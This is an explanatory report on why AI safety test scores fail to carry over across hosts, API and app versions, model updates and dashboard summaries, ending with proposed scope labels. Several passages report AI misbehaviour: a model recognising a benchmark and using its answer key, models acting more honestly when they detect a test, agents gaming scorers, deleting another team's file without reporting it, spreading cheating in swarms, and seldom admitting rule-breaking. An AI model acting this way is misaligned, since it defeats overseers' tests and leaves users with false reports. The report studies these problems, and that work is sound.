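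The result doesn't show that Fireworks served a worse model. All 1,703 of its calls had the correct format, and on some prompts it may be better to answer without a tool. The test uses Moonshot's API as the standard, which Moonshot sells in competition with the other hosts. A customer can conclude that the two services behaved differently on that date, but would have to compare finished work to learn which was better.

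Two hosts can also have the same total while calling tools in different conversations. For example, each might call a tool in 1,958 conversations, with only 1,500 in common. The test therefore includes a similarity score (F1), which would be 77% in this case. To interpret that score, a tester also needs to know how similar the results of two runs on Moonshot's API are.

A faulty prompt template can worsen a model's results even when the weights are identical. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's nearly perfect tool-calling results using vLLM, a program that many hosts use to run models. It recommends using copies of Kimi K2 with a corrected template. Moonshot's later set of checks covers more kinds of fault. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that long mathematics answers can expose rounding errors and memory bugs that short benchmarks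 miss, while questions about images test how the host prepares pictures. A host could pass the tool-calling check and still have faults in any of these areas.

### The API and the app

Most people use a chatbot through an app, but researchers usually test through an API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects scores by sending identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the app and the closest matching API. They repeated each prompt five times, turned off memory, and submitted the app and API prompts within seconds of each other so that an update between them was unlikely.

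Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, with a standard error of 1.1. All seven systems scored higher, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Individual results varied much more. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API.

The route also changed which model scored higher. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API, but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in the app. The API and app rankings agreed well when scores were widely spread. Their correlation was 0.96 on a factual test with scores from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%. Someone choosing between models with similar API scores therefore has little reason to expect the model that scores higher through the API to also score higher in the app.

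Wang and colleagues tried to imitate the apps through the API by adding system prompts that people had published as the apps' own. This made the API's answers about as variable as the apps', but the average size of the accuracy gap hardly changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point average.) Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy.

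The results support the conclusion in the paper's title, but they don't prove the broader claim that the apps are worse products. The companies don't reveal exactly which model answers in the app, so some of the gap may come from different models. The researchers also switched off web search and other tools where they could, and an app with its usual tools might do better.

Either the API or the app can give the more favourable result. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 showed more harmless responses in its app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports differences in both directions between ChatGPT and the API models that OpenAI offers as a way to evaluate what ChatGPT users see. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants graded the replies. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much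 bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app was worse. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route.

An extreme case comes from *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which asked models to score a pseudo-scientific claim. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave the claim an average score of 75 through the API, with little variation. In the web version, the claim scored 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. Two reports could therefore cite accurate data and still disagree about whether Grok accepts the claim.

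### The dispute over election answers

This difference became a public argument before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) describes a test of seven AI services on common voter questions about 63 close races. The nonprofit took the questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

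According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active because the nonprofit had done part of the research through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had separately checked Claude's answers through both the API and the web interface and found them comparable.

Anthropic points out a gap in the argument, but "may not have been active" isn't evidence that the app did better. The nonprofit's comparison is the right kind of evidence to close the gap, though its strength depends on the number of questions and the size of the difference in error rates. If the nonprofit had checked 60 independent answers by each route and found 20 errors in each set, the true error rates could still differ by about 17 percentage points. NPR's account gives no figures for the comparison,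 so it supports the nonprofit's position but doesn't settle the matter.

If a tester reaches some chatbots through an API and others through a website, the ranking also compares those routes. The nonprofit's announcement doesn't identify the route for each service. A cautious reader could still conclude that the tested version of Claude made far too many errors for a voter to rely on it, since a developer could build a voting guide on the same API.

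Meta made a similar objection in 2024, when researchers found that its Llama 2 model gave false voting information. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reports that Meta pointed out that Llama 2 was for developers and that the public used another product, Meta AI. The company had put the same prompts to Meta AI and said that most responses directed people to official sources. That result was more useful than the objection alone, but it doesn't show how often the other responses were wrong.

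Testing the app is also difficult because two users may not get the same app. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on a study that used 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the election. Every question was asked four times from each account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repeats let researchers subtract this ordinary variation from the difference between the two settings.

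Memory had a small effect. Two AI judges rated each answer's political slant on a seven-point scale. An answer with memory and an answer without it differed by about 0.1 points more than two answers from the same setting did. With memory on, answers also moved slightly towards the user's own party. The study measured slant in ChatGPT, so it can't settle the argument about errors in Claude, but its design would work for that question. Volunteers could ask Claude about registration deadlines from their own accounts while a tester sent the same questions through the API.

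### Adding another developer's model

"Adding a provider" can also mean putting a second developer's model through a test built around the first developer's. Assistant A's tester might send the same 400 requests to Assistant B and publish the two flag rates side by side, though the test may favour either assistant.

The detector is one possible source of bias. The tester measured its specificity, 0.99, on responses from Assistant A. Suppose Assistant B often repeats a harmful request before refusing it, and the detector wrongly flags some of these refusals, so its specificity falls to 0.97. If both models give harmful responses 1.3% of the time and the sensitivity stays at 0.80, Assistant A will get about 8 flags and Assistant B about 16. A reader would think B was twice as harmful, when the models differ only in how they refuse.

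The choice of requests can also favor one assistant. If the tester collected requests that earlier versions of Assistant A had handled badly, the test would concentrate on A's weaknesses and probably miss some of B's. But if A's developer later trained the model on those requests, A would have the advantage. Artificial Analysis's hard subset of CritPt has a milder version of this bias. It leaves out problems that the seven leading models always solved, which would help an eighth model that failed some of them.

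To make the comparison fair, the tester could write new requests without looking at either model's responses, and have people label a sample of responses from both. The accounts and settings should match too. Wang and colleagues had Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT but Pro accounts for Claude and Gemini, so they compared each app with its own API rather than comparing the developers. Their data include scores for all three companies, so someone could easily rank the companies, but the study wasn't designed to support such a ranking.

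### The same name at a later date

Even if the developer's API were the only host, a test from March might not describe Assistant A in September. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for the API version of ChatGPT-5 with August results from Spiral-Bench, an earlier project that used the same conversation starters. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting outside help). By October the proportions had roughly reversed, although the API model's name was the same.

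A difference between the two projects' methods could have caused some of the change in ChatGPT-5's results. But ChatGPT-4o got similar results in both projects, so an update to ChatGPT-5 is a more likely explanation than a general change in method. An auditor who published the August result in October would have drawn an outdated conclusion from accurate data.

The effect of an update is harder to isolate when the questions also change. Before the election, the Princeton researchers found that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. They repeated the study about a week after the election, and Princeton CITP's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT then named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%. But the researchers had changed the questions to ask who the user should have voted for, and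 the past tense may have made ChatGPT more likely to answer. The product had changed too. Before the election, 78% of the answers to these questions cited the official voting-information service Democracy Works, and afterwards none did. The earlier figure therefore doesn't describe the later answers, but the two results can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the date or the software.

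Academic publishing is slow, which makes this problem widespread. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that many abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, also measured how far the tested models trailed the best ones publicly available at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

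The size of the gap is less certain than its existence because most papers don't give a test date, so the main estimate relies on inferred dates. Among the 746 papers with an explicit date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because the inferred dates are too late, which would exaggerate the lag, or because researchers who record dates also tend to use newer models.

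Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish a lag in time from a lag in tier, where researchers test a cheaper model even though its developer already offers a stronger one in the same family. They also find that only 21.2% of full papers on models that can reason at length before answering disclose whether that feature was on. As a remedy, they propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting how researchers set up and ran a model.

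An old test can still support a claim about what AI can do. If a 2024 model could write a convincing phishing email, then AI could do so in 2024, and later releases don't change that. Claims about what AI can't do go out of date much sooner, because a newer model may succeed.

### When the model recognises a test

All the differences so far come from the people who serve or test a model. A model may also respond to signs that it is being tested, so its behaviour could differ from ordinary use even with the same host, day and settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this happens. In one incident, which Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. It inferred that the questions might come from a benchmark, guessed which one, and then found and used the answer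 key.

Anthropic has also checked Claude's internal activity for signs that the model recognizes it is being evaluated, which it may do without saying so. These signs appeared on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Claude Opus 4.7 openly mentioned being in an evaluation in about 9% of the transcripts from a different test, so subtracting 9% from 26% would not show how often recognition goes unmentioned.

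Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide stronger evidence that it can. The researchers studied covert actions, such as a model secretly breaking its instructions. They saw more covert behaviour when they suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. A model that recognises a test could therefore look more honest than it is in use.

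Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* (ED) as the difference between two averages,

ED = *P*ₜ − *P*ᵤ,

where *P*ₜ is the rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts and *P*ᵤ is its rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use. (They write *P*ᵤ as *P* with a subscript D, for deployment.) The tasks and the scoring have to be the same in both. Otherwise the difference might come from harder tasks or from a detector that makes more mistakes in one context.

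They also prove that one overall average can't reveal the differential. If one model behaves well in every test and never in use, and another behaves well half the time in both, the two have the same average over an equal mixture of tests and use. But the first has an ED of 1 and the second an ED of 0. Most benchmarks provide even less information, because they have no results from contexts that resemble ordinary use.

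To estimate the differential for Assistant A, a tester could place the 400 requests in realistic chats, with the typos and background details that users include. If the detector flags 28 responses, or 7.0%, the ED is 2.0% − 7.0% = −5.0 percentage points. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims by how well the claims hold up given such a result.

| Category | Claim about Assistant A | What the differential does to it |
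|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "Assistant A can produce responses that the detector flags" | The claim stands, because the test produced 8 of them |
| ED-degraded | "About 2% of responses to such requests get flagged in use" | The claim needs a correction, or at least a warning that the rate in use is probably higher |
| ED-inverted | "At most 5% get flagged in use" | The test seemed to support the claim, but the estimated rate in use is 7% |
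| ED-undetermined | Any claim about use, if nobody has run the realistic version | Nobody can tell how far the test result carries over |

For a safety limit τ that a rate shouldn't exceed, inversion occurs when ED is below *P*ₜ − τ. Here the threshold is 2% − 5% = −3 points, and the ED of −5 points is below it. The same arithmetic applies whatever caused the difference. Assistant A may have recognised the test, or the background details may have made it more willing to help. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a tester can restrict a claim without first proving whether the model recognised the test.

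Vishwarupe and colleagues turn the idea into an audit procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), which adds the second context to an existing test and produces a restricted claim instead of another score. The audit starts from differences in behaviour, which outsiders can measure without seeing inside the model. Auditors can then add the model's statements about being tested, signs of recognition in its internal activity, and its sensitivity to particular cues. The paper applies TRACE to three past incidents, which illustrates the categories but doesn't show how reliably auditors could use TRACE on a new model.

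The hardest step is making the second context realistic. If Assistant A recognises the disguised requests as tests too, it may behave equally well in both versions, and the tester will find an ED near zero even though the rate in use is much higher. A small ED is therefore reassuring only if the tester has independent reason to think the disguise worked, such as a comparison with real conversations that users have agreed to share. Some tasks, including competition problems that exist only as tests, have no ordinary use to imitate, so claims about them have to be limited to the test conditions.

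## Dashboards and summaries: how the conditions of a test get lost

Assistant A's tester now has 1,200 responses from three hosts, and hardly anyone will read them. Most people will see a number on a dashboard or a news story about that number. At each step, someone has to shorten the results and may cut a condition that the claim depends on.

### From the run log to a headline

| Step | What a reader sees | What has gone |
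|---|---|---|
| Run log | 1,200 records, each with the request, response, host, model version, settings, time and detector score | Nothing yet |
| Report | "Three hosts answered the same 400 single-turn English requests for harmful help. One detector flagged 8, 8 and 26 responses, or 3.5% overall." | The responses, the settings, and which requests drew flags |
| Table row | "Assistant A, harmful requests: 3.5% flagged" | The separate hosts, the language, the single turn, the detector and the number of requests |
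| Coloured tile | "Safety 96.5%", in green | The words "harmful requests" and "flagged" |
| Headline | "Assistant A is safe 96.5% of the time" | Any sign that the number describes a test |

Much of this shortening is unavoidable, since a customer can't read 1,200 responses before choosing a chatbot. The report leaves out a lot but still describes the test correctly. The table row is the first version to leave out information that could change a decision. Someone who uses Host C would see 3.5%, although the detector flagged 6.5% of that host's responses.

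The row also omits that each conversation was a single message. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

The tile's number is 100% minus 3.5%, but the subtraction changes what the number seems to count. If the detector has the same error rates on all three hosts as it did on the developer's API, about 38 of the 1,200 responses are harmful and it misses about 8 of them. The "Safety" figure would then include those 8 harmful responses and exclude about 12 harmless ones that the detector wrongly flags.

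The headline can also make Assistant A sound worse than the test suggests, because a reader might conclude that 3.5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. If only one message in 1,000 asks for harmful help, and the detector flags 3.5% of the replies to those messages, that is about 3.5 flagged replies per 100,000 messages.

### Display choices that widen a claim

The biggest problem with Assistant A's tile is that it shows a category name where it should show a benchmark name. Even specialists often do this. When Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Gemini trailed other leading systems "in safety" and that Claude topped the rankings "in safety". The rankings came from particular tests, and different tests could have produced a different order. *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI*, a dashboard made by an individual, draws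 a shape for each model. According to its legend, a smaller shape means fewer guardrail bypasses and therefore a "safer model", but a model that refused every request would have the smallest shape.

Empty tiles cause a different mistake. Suppose the dashboard has a privacy tile for each model and Assistant A's is empty because nobody has run a suitable test. A reader scanning for red will find none in Assistant A's row and may assume it passed. Leaving out empty tiles makes this worse, because the reader can't see that a test is missing.

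Ranks can suggest differences that don't exist. If ten models all had a true flag rate of 2.0% and a tester sent each of them 400 requests, the lowest count would typically be about 4 flags and the highest 12 or 13. A table would rank the models from first to tenth, with the last apparently three times as harmful as the first. With a confidence interval beside each score, readers could see that the gap might be due to chance.

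Error bars don't correct for a test that was easier for some models than for others. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic cautions readers about its own estimates of how often models misbehave, because the researchers had searched for interesting failures and often tailored scenarios to the models they were working with. Another model's lower rate might partly mean that they hadn't found the setup most likely to make it fail. A ranking built from those estimates would leave out this warning.

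Dashboards also tend to show the latest result available for each model, so a March score may appear next to one from November, even if the model or the benchmark has changed in between. A date in each cell would let readers notice the difference, but a single "last updated" date for the page would hide it.

Finally, colours turn a measurement into a judgement. Suppose the dashboard shows scores of 95% and above in green and scores from 90% up to 95% in amber. Separate tiles for the three hosts would be green, green and amber, but the pooled tile is green. On a test of 400 requests, 20 flags would give a green tile and 21 an amber one. By choosing that cut-off, the designer decided how much harm is tolerable, but a reader sees only the colour.

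### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public dashboard of safety tests, on December 1, 2026. The dashboard has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Its most widely quoted benchmark measures *reward hacking*, or satisfying a task's scoring system without doing the task as intended. Gray Swan calls this cheating and reports the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios".

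*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

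| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, so these rates are good evidence that the models behave very differently in Gray Swan's scenarios. They are much weaker evidence about the order of models with similar rates. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain, and the difference between Astra and Sol is tiny by comparison.

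The averages also don't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%, and so would a model that cheated in 0.8% of its runs on every scenario. The first model might be a poor choice for a company whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a careful buyer can check those as well as the average.

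The 62.8% is also not the share of a user's own tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios rather than drawing them at random from people's work. It keeps the items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the items resemble their own tasks. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

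Other tests confirm that cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks. IT Brew reported that Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on the CheatBench benchmark, at 11%, and Muse Spark 1.3 had the second lowest, at 39%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* cites METR's finding that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. According to National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They "Cheat"*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested attempted to cheat. The institute counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the task's rules and the model uses it as a shortcut to a goal.

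A measured cheating rate also depends on how cheating is detected. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that testers usually rely on human inspection or model judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can record when a model uses one. This makes detection more reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model may use them more or less often than it finds others.

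A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may not apply to agents working together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when that cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that plans to run a team of agents therefore needs to test them as a team.

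Gray Swan files the benchmark under "Loss of control", one of the tracker's four catastrophic risks. Anthropic research from August 2026, which Faisal describes, gives some reason to do so, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But that is evidence about the effects of training, and it doesn't establish that a model with a rate of 4.1% is more likely to cause a catastrophe than one with 0.8%.

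The tracker also has many blank cells. Only 20 of its 78 model reports include a reward-hacking rate. The report on Astra contains 16 evaluation results, and the one on Gemini 4 Neon contains 8. Someone who remembers only that Grok and Gemini Flash came last could easily assume that a model missing from the list did better.

### How the rates changed in the retelling

Within days, journalists had described the same figures in several ways.

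| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Share of runs on "ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios | The original description |
| Faisal | Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the system in 62.8% of scenarios | Runs became scenarios |
| Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* | The two worst models use unfair tricks in more than half of all tasks | Test scenarios became all tasks |
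| Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* | The newest models cheat far less on "complex tasks" | Ordinary tasks became complex ones |
| Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* | "Here Are the Most Honest Ones" | Less cheating became honesty |

The first change is wrong because 62.8% of 25 scenarios would be 15.7, which is not a whole number. The error does little harm on its own, but it makes the test look like a list of scenarios that a model either passes or fails. The Austrian news site Heute made a more serious change, since "all tasks" includes everything people use these models for.

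The cheating rate doesn't measure whether models are "honest", because it doesn't show whether they admit to cheating. The AI Security Institute tested this separately by asking models whether they had broken the rules. The models acknowledged the behaviour and described it as wrong less than half of the time. Ranking models by honesty would require results like these for each model.

Shortening changed the meaning of the tracker's results even more for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often attackers succeeded within 15 attempts, which was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg gave the same number as an "attack success rate" without mentioning the 15 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, that chance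 would be about 17%, since 1 − 0.826^15 is about 0.943. Both figures are alarming, but a reader who took 94.3% as the chance for a single attempt would overestimate it more than fivefold.

iAfrica's headline adds that open models fared worst. That fits the prompt-injection results, in which Nemotron did worst and two of Google's closed models did best. On reward hacking, however, the four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, while the two highest rates belonged to closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer worried about cheating could therefore draw the wrong lesson from the headline.

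A short article can report test results without widening its claims. *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*, an Albanian report, notes that results depend on which risk the testers examine, and explains in one sentence that the prompt-injection figures relate to the scenarios in that test.

Language models can widen a text's claims when they summarise it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

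Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current ones. The study covered scientific research in general, and summaries of AI evaluations may differ. The results are still a good reason to check a machine-written summary of a safety report against the report itself, particularly to see whether the summary leaves out limits on who or what the researchers tested.

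### How much context is missing from the public record

Sometimes the original sources already lack the information a dashboard would need. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers published results, links them to benchmark descriptions and marks what is missing. They applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

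The first check was for a few basic settings needed to rerun a test. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. (Assistant A's tile shows the same figure by coincidence.) The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, which need more settings, every record lacked the evaluation plan and its limits.

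Developers documented these settings less often than outsiders did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported on, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% on average. Differences in which models and benchmarks they tested therefore can't explain the gap.

Documentation of the benchmarks was also thin. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. This figure is better evidence of what a reader can find in these combined databases than of how carefully people document their work. The system takes much of its information from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Details about the rest may exist in papers that the system didn't draw on. At least one of the fields that were always empty, which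 records whether a benchmark is still in use, depends on developers volunteering information to the new system.

Reuel and colleagues also looked for independent confirmation and found that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among the pairs with results from several parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. But among the 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) exceeded the threshold.

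Summarising the second percentage as "half of AI scores are wrong" would be a clear case of scope creep. The 94 groups make up about 0.2% of the 50,461 combinations, and organisations may choose to retest results that already look doubtful. A difference also doesn't show which score is wrong, and both may be accurate for different settings or hosts.

### A path back to the evidence

Reuel and colleagues give every score a five-level path so that readers can trace a number on a dashboard back to a particular test. A *family* contains related benchmarks, a *composite* presents several benchmarks together, and a *benchmark* has its own dataset and scoring method. A *split* is a part of a benchmark, and a *metric* is the scoring rule. Their example is a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The path for that score goes from the MATH family to Artificial Analysis's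 composite, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced-mathematics split, and the accuracy metric.

The path for Assistant A's tile might run from a family of refusal tests, through a composite called "Safety", to the 400-request benchmark, its single-turn English split and the share of responses that one detector didn't flag. A reader who followed it would learn that "Safety" meant this share, but not that three hosts had produced the responses, because the path describes the test, not the systems tested.

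The system adds four signals to each record. Reuel and colleagues based the signals on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who use evaluations, and they acknowledge that each signal has a limit.

| Signal | What it checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record contains the basic settings for a rerun | Ignores other causes of variation, such as hardware and random seeds |
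| Reporting completeness | How many of 28 fields contain information | Measures whether someone filled in a field, not whether the test was rigorous |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what known risks the benchmark carries | Relies on evaluators to state their own relationship to the developer, and on another tool to identify risks |
| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters | Uses the same threshold for every test and ignores sampling error |

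The last limit could matter for Assistant A. If the threshold means five percentage points, the system wouldn't flag the difference between the developer's API and Host C, which is 4.5 points and very unlikely to be due to chance. But it would flag a difference of three answers on a 40-question test.

The system offers a detailed view for researchers and a summary view for people such as policymakers, who told the interviewers that they had little time to piece together technical results. The detailed view lists the missing settings, which the summary view replaces with a plain-language note that nobody documented how the model was prompted. A short summary can therefore still show what is missing. The system doesn't grade records or mark them as passing or failing. The interviewees mostly liked it, but a systematic study of how people use it hasn't been done yet, so there is no good evidence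 yet that it helps them draw more accurate conclusions.

### The case for dashboards

Without dashboards, people would have to rely largely on developers' own reports, which use different tests and formats. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers for four kinds of risk. Its post *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* argues that developers' self-assessments aren't standardised or independently checked, and that one-off tests by outsiders don't track changes over time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the leaderboard as a way to replace developers' claims about their safeguards with a measure that anyone can check.

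Gray Swan's tracker puts models from competing developers through the same scenarios, so readers can compare them in a way that separate company reports rarely allow. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds the public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, although AI developers also pay it for private testing. Co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the results will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to iAfrica. If that happens, developers will have the strongest reason to improve whatever the dashboard displays, so a narrow test under a broad category name could lead them to focus too narrowly.

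Dashboards can also reveal problems that no single report shows. Reuel and colleagues could find disagreements between organisations only after combining their records and matching the different names used for the same model. A reader of one developer's report would not know that another tester had obtained a different score.

The same is true of Assistant A. If each host published only its own flag rate, a customer of Host C would see 6.5% and might think it was normal for the model. A dashboard with a row for each host would also show the other two hosts' rates of 2.0%, and the customer could ask Host C why its rate was higher. The tester had all three rates before pooling them into the green tile.

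## Scope labels: what to write beside a score

The green tile "Safety 96.5%" misleads because it doesn't show what the number counts. A scope label puts that information beside the score. Every label should have the same fields in the same order, so that readers can compare two scores and notice when a field is empty.

### A full label for Assistant A

Suppose that the run on the developer's API in the three-host test took place on March 3, 2026, with no system prompt and the default settings, and that the tester drew the 400 requests at random from a larger pool.

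| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System configuration | Assistant A, version 1.0, through the developer's API; no system prompt, default settings, no tools |
| Items and how the tester chose them | 400 requests for harmful help, drawn at random from the tester's own pool |
| Conditions | English; one message per conversation; one reply per request |
| Detector and its checked error | One detector. On a separate sample labelled by people, it flagged 80 of 100 harmful responses and 2 of 200 harmless ones |
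| Result with uncertainty | 8 of 400 flagged, or 2.0% (95% interval for the pool: 1.0% to 3.9%). After correction for detector error, about 1.3% harmful (0% to 4.1%) |
| Date and retest trigger | March 3, 2026. Retest if the developer changes the model, filters or default settings, and by September 3, 2026 in any case |
| Supported claim | "On the test date, the detector flagged about 2% of replies to single English requests of this kind, sent through the developer's API" |
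| Claims not supported | That the other 392 replies are harmless; that the result holds for other hosts, the app, other languages or longer conversations; that Assistant A protects private data |

Host C is a different configuration, so it needs its own label. Most of the entries would be the same, but the detector field would also need a note that nobody has checked the detector's error rate on Host C's replies.

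If the tester had written 400 requests and used them all, there would be no larger pool whose score needed estimating, so the label should leave out the interval.

For the detector, counts are more informative than the rates 0.80 and 0.99 because a reader can see that the 0.99, which strongly affects the corrected result, is based on only 2 mistakes in 200 responses.

A retest trigger works only if someone notices the change, and a host can update a model without telling anyone. The fixed date in September limits how long an unnoticed change can mislead people. After that date, the supported claim is still true of the system as it was on March 3, but nobody should use it to describe the current one.

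The list of unsupported claims can never be complete, so it should contain the ones readers are most likely to make. Spivey and Huang, whose software checks a model's output before a business acts on it, list what they evaluated beside what they don't claim. For example, they tested whether the software carries out an institution's policy faithfully, but they don't claim that the policy is clinically, legally or ethically correct. Assistant A's tester could add a similar entry, since the test doesn't show that the detector uses the right definition of harm.

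### A true tile that is still short

A dashboard has no room for eight fields beside every number. The designer can put the full label behind a link, but the tile itself should keep any detail that could change a reader's decision. For Assistant A, that means the host, the language and the single message per conversation. The detector's error rate can go behind the link, provided that the word "flagged" stays. The tile could then read:

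> Replies flagged as harmful: developer's API 2.0%, Host B 2.0%, Host C 6.5%
>
> 400 harmful English requests per host, one message each, March 2026

This version has no colour, because green would imply that someone had decided how much harm is acceptable. A designer who wants colours could print the rule, such as "green: under 5% flagged", and name whoever chose it. If only one line fits, "2.0% to 6.5% flagged, depending on host" is less informative but still true, and it gives Host C's customers a reason to look further.

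### Labels for the kind of evidence

A tester with many claims may want to give each one a one-word label. Spivey and Huang use seven such labels in a register of 99 claims from an earlier paper about their own system. The last column of the table applies the labels to Assistant A.

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Example for Assistant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPRODUCED | Someone recalculated a published number independently | 16 | A second person recounts the flags and gets 8 |
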